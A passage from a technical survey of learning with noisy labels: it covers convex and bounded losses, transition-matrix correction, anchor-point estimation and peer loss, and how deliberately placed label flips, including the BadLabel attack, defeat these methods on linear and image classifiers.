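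Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attributed the failure to the restriction to linear classifiers. Each of the three points keeps the label +1 with the same probability, so predicting that probability everywhere is optimal. A halfspace through the origin can't do this, because its score grows with distance from the boundary. A decision tree can make the optimal prediction, and their boosting algorithm found it in one step with an ordinary convex loss. Nearest-neighbor classifiers also succeeded, but when the same algorithm built linear classifiers, it failed as Long and Servedio had predicted.

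The abstract of the published 2023 version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, states without qualification, "Losses or algorithms are neither to blame." The 2022 text was more careful. It concluded that all three choices share the blame, and acknowledged that someone who wants a linear classifier for its simplicity may have to give up convexity.

Long and Servedio wrote in 2010 that their construction relies on the classifier being linear, and that boosters that build a branching program tolerate the noise. The failure requires both a convex potential and a restricted model, and a trainer can change either.

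A more flexible model helps against placed flips on these three points but doesn't remove the threat. A tree that treats each point separately misclassifies the penalizers only if an attacker flips more than half of their labels, which takes a budget just above 25% instead of 2.5%. But with such a tree, the attacker can pick any group to target, as in the ten-group example.

### The unhinged loss: tolerant and sometimes wrong

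The unhinged loss, 1 − z, is convex and symmetric, so it tolerates random noise even with linear classifiers. It escapes Long and Servedio's theorem because it has no lower limit, and for the same reason the trainer has to cap the length of w. The best w then points in the direction of the average of label times input:

w ∝ average of y·x

Van Rooyen and colleagues pointed out that this makes the tolerance easy to see, because flipping labels at random with rate η multiplies the expected average by 1 − 2η, which shortens it without changing its direction. They also proved that a strong enough penalty on the squared length of w gives the hinge loss the same solution and brings the solutions for other convex potentials as close to it as desired. The early stopping and weight caps that Long and Servedio ruled out don't have this effect.

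Noise tolerance guarantees only that the flips do no further harm. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a three-point dataset on which the classifier does badly even without flips. The points are (1, 0) and (γ, √(1 − γ²)), with a quarter of the examples each, and (γ, −2γ), with the other half. All the labels are +1 and correct. For γ = 0.05 the average is (0.29, 0.20). Used as the weight vector, it gives the third point a score of −0.006, so the classifier is wrong on half the data before any label is flipped. It is equally wrong at every rate of random noise below one half.

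This happens because the unhinged loss falls as fast when a correct prediction becomes more confident as when a wrong one improves. The second point therefore keeps tilting the average towards itself, even though it is already far on the correct side. Cross-entropy has its steepest slope on mistakes, so it would separate this clean dataset.

The same pattern can also appear in real data, in a milder form. On one of the datasets that van Rooyen and colleagues tested, the unhinged loss had a 19% error rate both with clean labels and with 20% noise, while the hinge loss's error rate rose from 5% to 21%. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss often does reasonably well in practice. Minimizing it is close to modeling each class as a round Gaussian cloud, so it suits data of roughly that shape.

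### A bounded loss that limits placed flips

The strongest positive result for chosen flips comes from Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.) They keep w at length 1 and minimize the average of

1 / (1 + exp(y(w·x)/σ))

This is the sigmoid loss with steepness 1/σ, so it is symmetric and never exceeds 1. If the inputs come from what they call a well-behaved distribution, about d/ε⁴ examples with d features are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for a halfspace with

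error ≤ C · opt + ε

with 99% probability. The constant C doesn't depend on the number of features or on where the flips are.

The 2bB bound applies only when training reaches the minimum, and gradient descent on a non-convex loss could get stuck elsewhere. The main lemma shows that, for a suitable σ, the gradient is nearly zero only where w points almost in the direction of the best halfspace or almost exactly the opposite way. The trainer keeps the candidate visited during descent that makes the fewest mistakes on the given labels.

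The bounded shape matters because the loss is almost flat far from the boundary. An example's influence on w shrinks roughly as exp(−|w·x|/σ), so a flip many σ from the boundary has almost no effect. An attacker therefore has to place flips in a narrow band around the boundary, where correct labels can outnumber them. With Gaussian inputs, a band of half-width σ = 0.1 holds 8% of the examples, so an attacker who can flip 1% of all labels can corrupt at most an eighth of those in the band.

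The band can be too narrow. At σ = 0.01 it contains only 0.8% of the examples, and the same attacker could flip every label in it. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore require σ to be at least a fixed multiple of opt. The final error grows with σ, so setting σ near this minimum makes the error proportional to opt. The trainer doesn't know opt, so the algorithm searches over values of σ. Under Massart noise, any small enough σ works because correct labels are in the majority at every input, however close to the boundary.

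Some multiple of b is unavoidable because, as in the ten-group example, an attacker can flip half the labels in the region where two halfspaces disagree, so that the data fit both equally well.

The theorem's weakness is the size of C. For a Gaussian distribution, the constants in the main lemma make it informative only when opt is below one in a billion. The constants in the proof are not meant to be tight, and the method may do far better, but the paper has no experiments to show this. The theorem establishes how the damage grows with the budget but gives no useful bound on the damage at a budget of 1%.

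### How much worse convex losses do

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no convex loss can match this, even on Gaussian inputs. Their attack flips labels far from the origin, except in one wedge, so that the flips all tilt the boundary the same way. A convex loss never becomes flatter as a mistake gets worse, so these distant examples keep their full influence. The same flips defeat every convex loss, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the trainer uses.

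The table gives the growth of the error, leaving out constants. A larger s means thinner tails.

| Inputs | Any convex loss, at least | Sigmoid loss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | opt · √log(1/opt) | opt |
| Log-concave (tails may shrink exponentially) | opt · log(1/opt) | opt |
| Heavy-tailed, s > 2 | opt^(1 − 1/s) | opt |

For Gaussian inputs the gap is small, and one case can be calculated using the unhinged loss. Suppose the true label is the sign of the first feature, and the attacker flips the examples whose second feature, multiplied by the label, is most negative. A budget b of 1% then produces an error of 2.2% on correct labels, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio is 2.7 at a budget of 0.1% and 3.2 at 0.01%. It grows without limit as b shrinks, but very slowly.

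Heavier tails are worse. With s = 3, cutting the budget by a factor of 100 reduces the lower bound on the error by a factor of only about 20.

In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) built a well-behaved distribution on which the minimizer of the logistic loss has an error of at least √opt/(60π). This lower bound grows like the square root of opt, as an earlier upper bound does, but it exceeds opt only when opt is below 0.003%. The construction relies on a density with abrupt jumps. If the density changes smoothly with direction and the tails are light, logistic regression achieves an error of opt up to a logarithmic factor.

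They also found a fix that takes little computation. Starting from the logistic solution, the trainer runs a second round of descent on a hinge-type loss within a restricted region. For light-tailed, well-behaved inputs, the resulting error is of order opt · ln(1/opt) + ε, whether or not the density is smooth, and the number of examples grows as d/ε² instead of d/ε⁴. Both steps are convex, so the theoretical advantage of a non-convex loss over a careful convex method is only a logarithmic factor here.

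A similar contrast appears when the trainer also wants protection against small changes to the inputs. In *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) proved error bounds of order √opt for cross-entropy and opt for a sigmoid-shaped loss, where opt now counts errors under such changes.

### What the assumption about inputs excludes

A well-behaved distribution has mean zero and equal variance in every direction. Its projection onto any plane must have a density that is not too low near the origin, is not too high anywhere, and falls off with distance. Gaussian distributions qualify, and so do some with quite heavy tails.

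Any dataset concentrated on a few points fails the condition, including both three-point examples and the ten groups. Datasets with yes-or-no features fail it too, as do those whose classes are separated by an empty gap. In these cases, an attacker can find a cluster to take over or a distant point with great influence. The condition concerns only the inputs, so flipping labels can't make a dataset fail it, but the theorem guarantees nothing for data that didn't already meet it.

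Without any condition, minimizing the logistic loss can fail almost completely. Ji and colleagues cite a constructed distribution on which the minimizer has an error of 1 − opt. A different loss can't fix this in general. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) proves that if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing, whatever form its classifier takes.

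Even for Gaussian inputs, efficient algorithms seem unable to reach error opt + ε. The running time of known methods grows as d to a power that depends on 1/ε, and there is evidence that this is necessary. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) links the difficulty to Learning With Errors, another problem that modern cryptography relies on. A constant multiple of opt is therefore close to the best error that a fast algorithm can guarantee.

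Massart noise, where the flip rate is at most η, is easier to handle. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for arbitrary input distributions, settling a question open since 1988. The algorithm's error on the given labels is at most η + ε. Until then, according to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), no known efficient algorithm could guarantee even 49% error when the flip rate was at most 1%.

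Like Im and Grigas's bound, this guarantee depends on the highest flip rate at any input, so it is weak against concentrated flips. It no longer applies once an attacker flips a majority of the labels at some input.

### Results since 2024

Recent papers relax the assumptions about inputs or check them. *Efficient Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) gives an algorithm that either rejects the data or returns a halfspace with an error of order √opt + ε, up to logarithmic factors. If the inputs are Gaussian, it accepts with high probability. The boundary no longer has to pass through the origin. Because of the square root, when opt is 1%, the guaranteed error is of order 10%. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) gets close to the optimal error under the milder Massart noise, but the number of examples it needs is d raised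 to a power that grows with the desired accuracy.

Other authors assume a wide margin, meaning that no input lies near the true boundary. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) adds conditions on the distribution and shows that a learner can then tolerate a constant rate of corruption. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends the approach to rules that use only a few of many features. It also includes a theorem for placed flips in the sense used here, where an adversary sees the sample and flips any labels, up to a fixed share. The learner can still reach any target error ε if the margin is wide enough for that target.

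The margin makes this improvement on a multiple of b possible. To confuse the learner, an attacker needs two plausible rules that differ on a small share of the inputs, and a wide margin leaves few such pairs. But the theorem lets the attacker flip at most one label in 2³², which means none at all in a training set of fewer than four billion examples.

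## Transition-matrix correction under random and placed flips

Most of the losses described so far take no account of how often labels go wrong. Loss correction does. Suppose a trainer knows that 12% of class A carries the label B and that class B has no wrong labels. The trainer can then adjust an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy so that random flips cancel on average. The rates go into the transition matrix T, where T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. For the class-conditional row of the ten-group table, T is

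| True class | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

### Backward and forward correction

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), looked for a two-class loss whose average over random flips equals the original loss on the correct label. Write L(A) and L(B) for the original losses on the two labels, and η_A and η_B for the flip rates of the two classes. The corrected losses have to satisfy

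(1 − η_A) · corrected(A) + η_A · corrected(B) = L(A)

η_B · corrected(A) + (1 − η_B) · corrected(B) = L(B)

Solving the two equations gives

corrected(A) = [(1 − η_B) · L(A) − η_A · L(B)] / (1 − η_A − η_B)

corrected(B) = [(1 − η_A) · L(B) − η_B · L(A)] / (1 − η_A − η_B)

If a classifier gives an example of class A a probability of 0.9 for A, its cross-entropy is 0.105 on the label A and 2.303 on B. With the matrix above, the corrected loss is −0.194 on A and 2.303 on B. Since the example keeps its label 88% of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.88 · (−0.194) + 0.12 · 2.303, which equals the original loss of 0.105 on A. The corrected loss on A can be negative because it has to offset the higher loss when the label is flipped to B.

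*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended this to any number of classes. Its method, called backward correction, multiplies the vector of losses on all possible labels by the inverse of T. Random flips multiply the expected losses by T, which cancels the inverse.

Their other method, forward correction, applies T to the predictions instead. If the network gives class i the probability p_i, the predicted probability of seeing the label j is

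p_1 · T_1j + p_2 · T_2j + … + p_c · T_cj

and the loss is the cross-entropy of that probability. In the same example, the label A has a probability of 0.88 · 0.9 = 0.792 and a loss of 0.233, while B has a probability of 0.208 and a loss of 1.570. Patrini and colleagues proved that, for cross-entropy and similar losses, a sufficiently flexible network that minimizes the forward-corrected noisy risk also minimizes the clean risk. Backward correction has a stronger guarantee, because its noisy risk equals the clean risk for every classifier and not only at the minimum.

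Both proofs only require T to be invertible. The correct label doesn't have to be in the majority, so correction can work where MAE can't. Patrini and colleagues tested this by flipping 60% of the labels in some classes to a similar class, such as deer to horse. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10, 32-layer network | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no added flips | 97.9% | 90.1% | 68.5% |
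| Cross-entropy | 53.0% | 53.6% | 17.1% |
| Backward, true T | 93.0% | 74.3% | 36.8% |
| Forward, true T | 97.3% | 87.6% | 68.4% |
| Backward, estimated T | 67.4% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| Forward, estimated T | 64.9% | 77.6% | 15.9% |

Forward correction with the true T came within three points of training without added flips on all three datasets. Patrini and colleagues suspected that backward correction did worse for numerical reasons, since it combines the losses on all labels using coefficients that can differ by orders of magnitude.

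### Estimating the matrix

A trainer rarely knows T. Patrini and colleagues estimated it from the noisy labels alone, using what later papers call anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to one class. If an image is certainly a cat, the probabilities of its possible labels are the "cat" row of T. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the noisy labels.
2. For each class, find the example to which the network gives that label the highest probability. (In most experiments Patrini and colleagues took the 97th percentile instead of the maximum.)
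3. Use the network's probabilities for all labels at that example as the class's row of T.
4. Train again with the corrected loss.

The estimate of T is correct if every class has an anchor point and the first network has learned the noisy label probabilities accurately. Patrini and colleagues report that using an estimated T instead of the true one lowered accuracy by a median of 10 points. On CIFAR-100 with 60% flips, it eliminated the entire gain from forward correction. They attributed this to the high noise and to having only 500 images per class.

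Small errors in T can change the predicted class. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives a five-class example in which the true matrix leads to probabilities of 0.30 for the fourth class and 0.25 for the third. Changing two entries of T, by a total of 2% of the sum of all its entries, lowers the fourth class to 0.26 and raises the third to 0.28, so the prediction switches from the fourth class to the third.

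The same paper proposes T-Revision, which adds a correction ΔT to the anchor-point estimate and learns ΔT together with the classifier. The loss weights each example by the estimated clean probability of its label divided by the estimated noisy probability. For the prediction of 0.9 above, an A label has a weight of 0.9/0.792, or 1.14, and a B label 0.1/0.208, or 0.48. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, forward correction reached 77.9% accuracy alone and 81.1% with a revised T, while the weighted loss with a revised T reached 83.4%. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a student course report, notes that negative entries in the revised matrix can make the weighted loss negative and training unstable.

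A small set of trusted labels makes T much easier to estimate. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) first fits a network to the untrusted labels, then averages its predicted label probabilities over the trusted examples of each class to get that class's row of T. A final network is then trained with forward correction on the untrusted examples and ordinary cross-entropy on the trusted ones.

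Hendrycks and colleagues measured test error at eleven flip rates from 0% to 100% and summarized it as the area under the error curve. With flips to a single wrong class on CIFAR-10 and 5% of the data trusted, the area was 6.6% for their method, 38.6% for forward correction with anchor points and 53.3% for no correction. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 27.1%, 61.6% and 62.1%.

Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, re-estimate T at every training step because their method also relabels examples during training, which changes the true flip rates. Each estimate uses a small batch with K trusted examples per class. Their bound on the probability that an entry of T is off by more than ε includes the term 2·exp(−2ε²K). For ε = 0.1, getting this term below 4% takes about 200 trusted examples per class in each batch, although they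 found that much smaller batches did not necessarily hurt accuracy.

### Losses that need no matrix

Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, avoid T altogether. Their peer loss subtracts the loss on a mismatched pair, which combines the input x′ of one random example with the label y″ of another:

peer loss = L(f(x), y) − L(f(x′), y″)

With two classes and class-conditional noise, the expected value of the first term is

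(1 − η_A − η_B) · clean risk + E[η_A · L(f(x), B) + η_B · L(f(x), A)]

The second part of this expression depends only on the inputs, so it also appears in the expected loss on mismatched pairs, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is

noisy peer risk = (1 − η_A − η_B) · clean peer risk

With zero-one loss and two classes of equal size, minimizing the peer risk therefore gives the most accurate classifier in the family. With unequal classes, it gives the classifier with the lowest sum of the two classes' error rates, and Liu and Guo proved that the resulting drop in accuracy is at most the difference between the class shares. On the Splice dataset, with balanced classes and 40% of the labels in each class flipped at random, peer loss reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues using the true flip rates and 62.6% for cross-entropy.

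In *L_DMI*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2019) obtained a similar guarantee from a table of how often each prediction occurs with each label. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the table's determinant, and random flips multiply the determinant by a constant. Both proofs assume that flips within a class do not depend on the input.

### Same matrix, different damage

T has one row per class, so it can't show where within a class the flips are. In the ten-group example, 60 random flips in class A and 60 flips placed in group 1 both give the matrix at the start of this section.

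Correction changes the share of A labels that a group needs before the classifier predicts A. Without correction the share is one half. For two classes, Natarajan and colleagues showed that the right threshold is

(1 − η_A + η_B) / 2

When each group has its own prediction, forward and backward correction both lead to this threshold. With classes of equal size, the threshold equals the overall share of A labels, so peer loss with zero-one loss and the determinant loss of Xu and colleagues also lead to it. For the matrix above, the threshold is 44%.

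If the flips fall at random, each group in class A has about 88 A labels, well above the threshold, and forward correction gives A a probability of about 1. If the attacker places all the flips in group 1, that group has 40 A labels, and forward correction gives A a probability of 0.40/0.88, or 0.45. The classifier therefore predicts B for the group and gets a tenth of all inputs wrong, the same as without correction.

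The number of flips the attacker needs changes a little. If T is symmetric, η_A equals η_B, the threshold stays at one half and 51 flips are enough. If T is exact, each flip in group 1 also raises η_A and lowers the threshold. After k flips, the share of A labels is 1 − k/100 and the threshold is (1 − k/500)/2. The share falls below the threshold once k exceeds 55.6, so the attacker needs at least 56 flips, and 60 still succeed.

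The lower threshold makes class B easier to attack, because after those 60 flips a group in class B needs fewer A labels to be misclassified. With T updated to stay exact, 49 flips are enough. The table compares the minimum number of flips needed with and without an exact T.

| Groups attacked | Flips needed, no correction | Flips needed, exact T |
|---|---|---|
| One group in class A | 51 | 56 |
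| Two groups in class A | 102 | 126 |
| One group in each class | 102 | 101 |

With correction, an attacker therefore needs more flips if they are concentrated on one class, but no more than without correction if they are split between the classes, and rounding even reduces that number by one.

An exact formula shows the error that remains. In a group of class A where the share of wrong labels is η_g, the average backward-corrected loss is

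L(A) + (η_g − η_A)/(1 − η_A − η_B) · (L(B) − L(A))

The added term is zero only if the group's flip rate equals the class average. In group 1 the multiplier is 0.48/0.88, or 0.55, so the loss on the wrong label counts for more than half of the total. In groups 2 to 5 the multiplier is −0.14, because the correction compensates for flips that never happened there.

Linear classifiers show the same failure at a smaller budget. On the three-point dataset of Long and Servedio, backward correction with the true rate undoes the harm from random flips because it makes the expected loss equal to the clean loss. It does not undo the attack on the large-margin point described earlier, which has a budget of 2.5%. The exact T for this attack has a flip rate of 2.5% for the positive class. The corrected loss has its minimum at w = (4.34, 4.98), where the classifier gives the correct class a probability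 of 0.49 on half of the examples and so still misclassifies them.

Forward correction does have one property that helps against placed flips. If every entry of T is positive, the predicted probability of a label can't fall below the smallest entry, so cross-entropy becomes a bounded loss. The limit derived earlier for bounded losses then applies. With two classes, a symmetric T at rate η and no wrong labels other than the placed ones, it gives

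error rate ≤ 2b · ln((1 − η)/η) / ln(2(1 − η))

on the training examples, provided some classifier can come arbitrarily close to being perfect and fully confident, and training reaches the minimum. The limit is 8.7b at η = 6%, 5.9b at 20% and 4.4b at 40%. It approaches 4b, the figure from the same argument for MAE, as η approaches one half. The rate in T is then just a setting that limits the influence of each label. The exact matrix for the 60 flips has a zero in it and loses this protection, because the loss on an A label again grows without limit as the predicted probability of A approaches zero.

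### How much one flip counts

Backward correction multiplies the effect of each flip on the training objective. At a symmetric rate η with two classes, the corrected loss can be written as

[L(given) + L(other)]/2 + [L(given) − L(other)] / (2(1 − 2η))

where "given" is the example's label and "other" is the opposite one. Only the second term changes sign when an attacker flips the label. The uncorrected loss has the same form with η set to zero, so correction multiplies the change by 1/(1 − 2η). The factor is 1.14 at η = 6%, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%. A corrected loss for the preference data of language models has the same factor.

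The fivefold effect applies to correct labels as well as flipped ones. For a symmetric loss the first term is constant, so the correction rescales the differences between classifiers and leaves their order unchanged. In the ten groups, even with cross-entropy, the majority label in each group still determines the prediction, and the attacker needs 51 flips as before.

The factor describes a real weakness when random noise has already flipped 40% of the labels. A group of 100 then has about 60 correct labels and 40 wrong ones, so an attacker needs only 11 more flips to give the wrong label a majority, about a fifth of the 51 needed if all the labels were correct. This weakness comes from the random flips rather than the correction, because uncorrected zero-one loss and MAE would fail after the same 11 flips.

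Correction makes a difference when part of the objective doesn't scale with the loss on the labels, such as the penalty on large weights that many trainers add. With a symmetric loss, backward correction at a 40% flip rate multiplies the label-dependent part of the loss by five, which has the same effect as cutting that penalty to a fifth. This can let a network bend its boundary around a small flipped cluster that the full penalty would have smoothed over. Trusted examples with an ordinary, uncorrected loss also keep their original scale, so it takes five trusted labels to balance the label-dependent part of one flipped label.

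The rescaling also makes memorization worse. At η = 40% the corrected cross-entropy is 3 · L(given) − 2 · L(other). As the network becomes certain of the given label, L(other) grows without limit, so the corrected loss falls without limit. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering the objective by becoming more confident in the given labels, including the wrong ones.

When the flips are only random, the factor 1/(1 − η_A − η_B) mainly raises the amount of data a trainer needs. In the error bound of Natarajan and colleagues, the constant that multiplies the complexity of the classifier family grows in proportion to this factor.

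### Correction does not prevent memorization

Forward correction puts a lower limit on the training loss, but the limit is too low to stop a network from memorizing noisy labels. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (Toner and Storkey, 2023) shows this for two classes with 40% symmetric noise. A network that memorizes the given labels and is certain of each one predicts it with probability 0.6 after the correction, for a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.511. A network that is certain of every correct label has a higher average loss, 0.673.

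Toner and Storkey proposed a floor on the training loss. They replace the average loss of each batch with its distance from a bound B, so that training reverses direction whenever the loss drops below B. If the classes are separable, a trainer can estimate B from the average flip rate alone. They also showed that GCE is itself a forward correction, with a nonlinear function in place of the transition matrix T. That function corresponds to annotators who make few mistakes on clear examples and many on ambiguous ones.

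Their analysis concerns random noise, but the floor also affects placed flips. With a symmetric T, the average loss of a correct and fully confident classifier depends only on the number of wrong labels, not on where they are. In the ten-group example with T at 6%, this loss is 0.227, which is also the floor. If all 60 flips are in group 1, ordinary forward correction reaches a lower loss of 0.123 by getting that group wrong. The floor removes that advantage, and the correct classifier is again a minimizer. But so is every other classifier with an average loss of 0.227, including some that get group 1 wrong, so the floor alone does not lead training to the correct one.

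### Attacks on anchor points

The calculations so far assumed that the trainer knew T exactly. Estimating T from anchor points is less accurate when the flips are concentrated. With 60 flips in group 1, the network's most confident A predictions are in groups 2 to 5, where every label is correct. The estimated flip rate for class A is therefore zero, T is the identity matrix, and the correction does nothing. The attacker again needs only 51 flips, down from 56 with the exact T. Causing this error takes no special effort, because flips away from the clearest examples don't affect the estimate.

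An attacker can also push the estimate the other way by flipping labels on typical examples that the network would otherwise classify confidently. In a version of the ten-group example where some inputs are truly ambiguous, group 1 is still entirely class A, but the correct labels are 70 A and 30 B in each of groups 2 to 5, and 40 A and 60 B in group 6. Groups 7 to 10 are entirely class B. Before any attack, the anchor point for A is in group 1, T is the identity matrix, and the classifier correctly predicts B for group 6.

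Now the attacker flips 30 labels in group 1. The highest probability of A in any group is then 0.7, so the estimated flip rate for class A is 30%, although only 30 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The threshold for predicting A drops to 35%, so group 6, which the attacker never touched and which has 40% A labels, gets the prediction A.

Using 30 flips to change the prediction in one such group is inefficient, because 11 flips within group 6 would have the same effect. The attack is worthwhile when there are many ambiguous groups, since the same 30 flips change the prediction in every group whose share of A labels is between 35% and 50%. The attack also has to affect all the clear examples of a class, because if another group were entirely class A, the estimator would use that one. Taking the 97th percentile instead of the maximum makes the attack somewhat easier, because a few remaining clear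 examples no longer protect the estimate.

Indirect evidence suggests that losing the clearest examples does harm. In CIFAR-100 tests reported in *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*, removing the 20% of images with the highest estimated class probabilities before adding 50% symmetric noise reduced forward correction's accuracy from 44.7% to 39.3%. Co-teaching, which doesn't use T, lost only 1.3 points. T-Revision raised the two forward-correction scores to 50.5% and 44.6% but did not close the gap. The flips in these tests were random. Later experiments tested T-Revision and peer loss against crafted flips, and they belong with the other tests on image and graph classifiers.

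### A matrix for each input, or trusted labels

The trainer could instead let T vary with the input. If the trainer somehow knew that 60% of the A labels in group 1 had become B, forward correction with a separate matrix for that group would give A a probability of 0.40/0.40, or 1. The attacker could then defeat the correction only by flipping all 100 labels, which would make the group's matrix non-invertible.

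The labels don't determine such a matrix, however. Group 1, with 40 A labels and 60 B labels, could be class A with a 60% flip rate, class B with a 40% flip rate, or an ambiguous group with no flips. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* makes the general point that any noisy probabilities at an input can come from different clean probabilities combined with different matrices. More data of the same kind therefore can't identify the right matrix.

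Extra assumptions can help estimate a separate transition matrix for each input. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier work on input-dependent noise considered two classes and assumed that the noisy and true labels agree on average. If an attacker flips most of the labels in a group of inputs from class A to class B, assuming that the majority label is correct would select B. Assuming that flip rates change smoothly across inputs would help only if the attacker's target isn't a smooth region. Input-specific matrices appear to be untested against placed flips.

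Trusted labels add information that the attacker doesn't control, but most of it is lost if the trainer uses them only to estimate one T for all inputs. Suppose the trainer has five extra trusted examples from each of the ten groups. The network fitted to the untrusted labels gives A a probability of 0.4 in group 1 and 1 in groups 2 to 5. This probability averages 0.88 over the 25 trusted examples of class A, so the method of Hendrycks and colleagues recovers T exactly, despite the placed flips. Using the exact T raises the number of flips required to 56, which is still fewer than the 60 the attacker placed in group 1.

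The trusted examples also enter the final training directly, without correction. In group 1, the objective then has 40 A labels and 60 B labels under forward correction, plus five trusted A labels under plain cross-entropy. The best probability for A rises from 0.45 to 0.49, so the prediction is still wrong. Eight trusted labels in the group would be enough to make the prediction correct.

The trainer would do better to compare trusted labels with predictions region by region. In group 1, all five trusted labels are A but the classifier predicts B, which is strong evidence of a problem there. This comparison works only if the trusted set includes examples from the region the attacker targeted. If an attacker targets a cluster of 50 images in a training set of 50,000, a random trusted set of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none of them.

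Hendrycks and colleagues named data poisoning as a reason to expect severe label corruption, but they drew their flips at random from a matrix. Kye and colleagues used random flips and the natural errors in Clothing1M, which depend on the input. Their good results on Clothing1M suggest that a single transition matrix T from trusted data can handle some input-dependent noise, though nobody placed those errors to defeat the matrix.

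## Tests on image and graph classifiers trained with crafted flips

Most of the deliberate flips considered so far were in small constructed datasets. The broadest test on real images is *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024). They used an algorithm to choose which labels to corrupt, then trained classifiers on the corrupted data with eleven methods designed for noisy labels, including T-Revision and peer loss.

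### How BadLabel chooses its flips

The attacker starts with correct labels and trains an ordinary network on them with cross-entropy. The algorithm keeps a score for each class on each example, starting at 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. After every epoch the score of class j on example x changes:

new score = old score − α · (−ln p_j)

Here p_j is the probability the network gives class j, and α is 0.1. The part in brackets is the loss the example would have if its label were j, so the scores of implausible classes fall fastest. The algorithm also rescales each example's scores after every epoch. At the end of training, the attacker ranks the examples by their lowest score and, starting from the lowest, relabels each with its lowest-scoring class until the flip budget runs out.

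Suppose the network gives a clear photograph of a truck a probability of 0.0001 for "frog". That label would have a loss of 9.2, so its score drops by 0.92. On a blurry photograph whose least likely class has a probability of 0.01, the lowest score drops by only 0.46. The attacker therefore flips the truck first. (The pseudocode suggests softmax for the rescaling. Softmax at least halves the effect of earlier epochs each time, so the final scores would mostly reflect the last few epochs, when the network is most confident.)

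The flips therefore fall on clear examples, far from the boundaries between classes. They also form clusters, probably because similar images tend to have the same least likely class. In a three-class illustration by Zhang and colleagues, wrong labels are thinly scattered under symmetric noise, lie along the boundaries under instance-dependent noise, and form solid patches inside a class under BadLabel.

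Clear examples are good targets for an attacker who relabels whole regions, because when all the labels in a region are A and correct, every flip can produce a mistake. If half the labels are A and half are B, changing every A to B does no harm, since a classifier that predicts B there is as accurate as one that predicts A.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) similarly argued in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that the most harmful noise relabels examples whose true class is furthest ahead of the next most likely class, and gives them that second class as their label. (BadLabel picks similar examples but gives them the least plausible label.) In their tests on two-dimensional synthetic data, this noise clearly reduced a small network's accuracy at flip rates of 10% and 20%, while evenly spread noise did little harm.

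An earlier paper, *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018), also found that nearest-neighbor classifiers and, by extension, image networks resist wrong labels that are spread randomly but not ones that are concentrated locally. A nearest-neighbor classifier takes a vote among the closest training examples, so a cluster of flipped labels can outnumber the correct ones.

### Results at 20% and 40%

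Zhang and colleagues tested flip rates from 20% to 80% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. They used the same network design, an 18-layer ResNet, to craft the flips and to test the methods. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Method | 20%, symmetric | 20%, BadLabel | 40%, symmetric | 40%, BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 85.2% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 58.8% |
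| T-Revision | 89.8% | 77.0% | 86.8% | 57.2% |
| Peer loss | 90.9% | 75.3% | 87.1% | 55.8% |
| Co-teaching | 89.2% | 80.4% | 84.8% | 56.8% |
| ELR | 92.9% | 85.7% | 91.3% | 62.6% |
| DivideMix | 96.2% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 58.4% |
| SOP | 96.2% | 85.0% | 95.6% | 66.3% |
| ProMix | 97.4% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 48.4% |

Co-teaching, DivideMix and ProMix are designed to pick out the correctly labeled examples. ELR keeps the network close to its own early predictions, and SOP fits an extra term for each example to account for a wrong label.

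T-Revision and peer loss each scored about seven points above cross-entropy alone with 40% symmetric noise, but slightly below it with BadLabel. At 20% the differences were within the variation between runs. Several other methods still helped at 20%, and ProMix lost only about two points compared with symmetric noise. But at 40% ProMix scored ten points below cross-entropy, and seven of the eleven methods did no better than cross-entropy.

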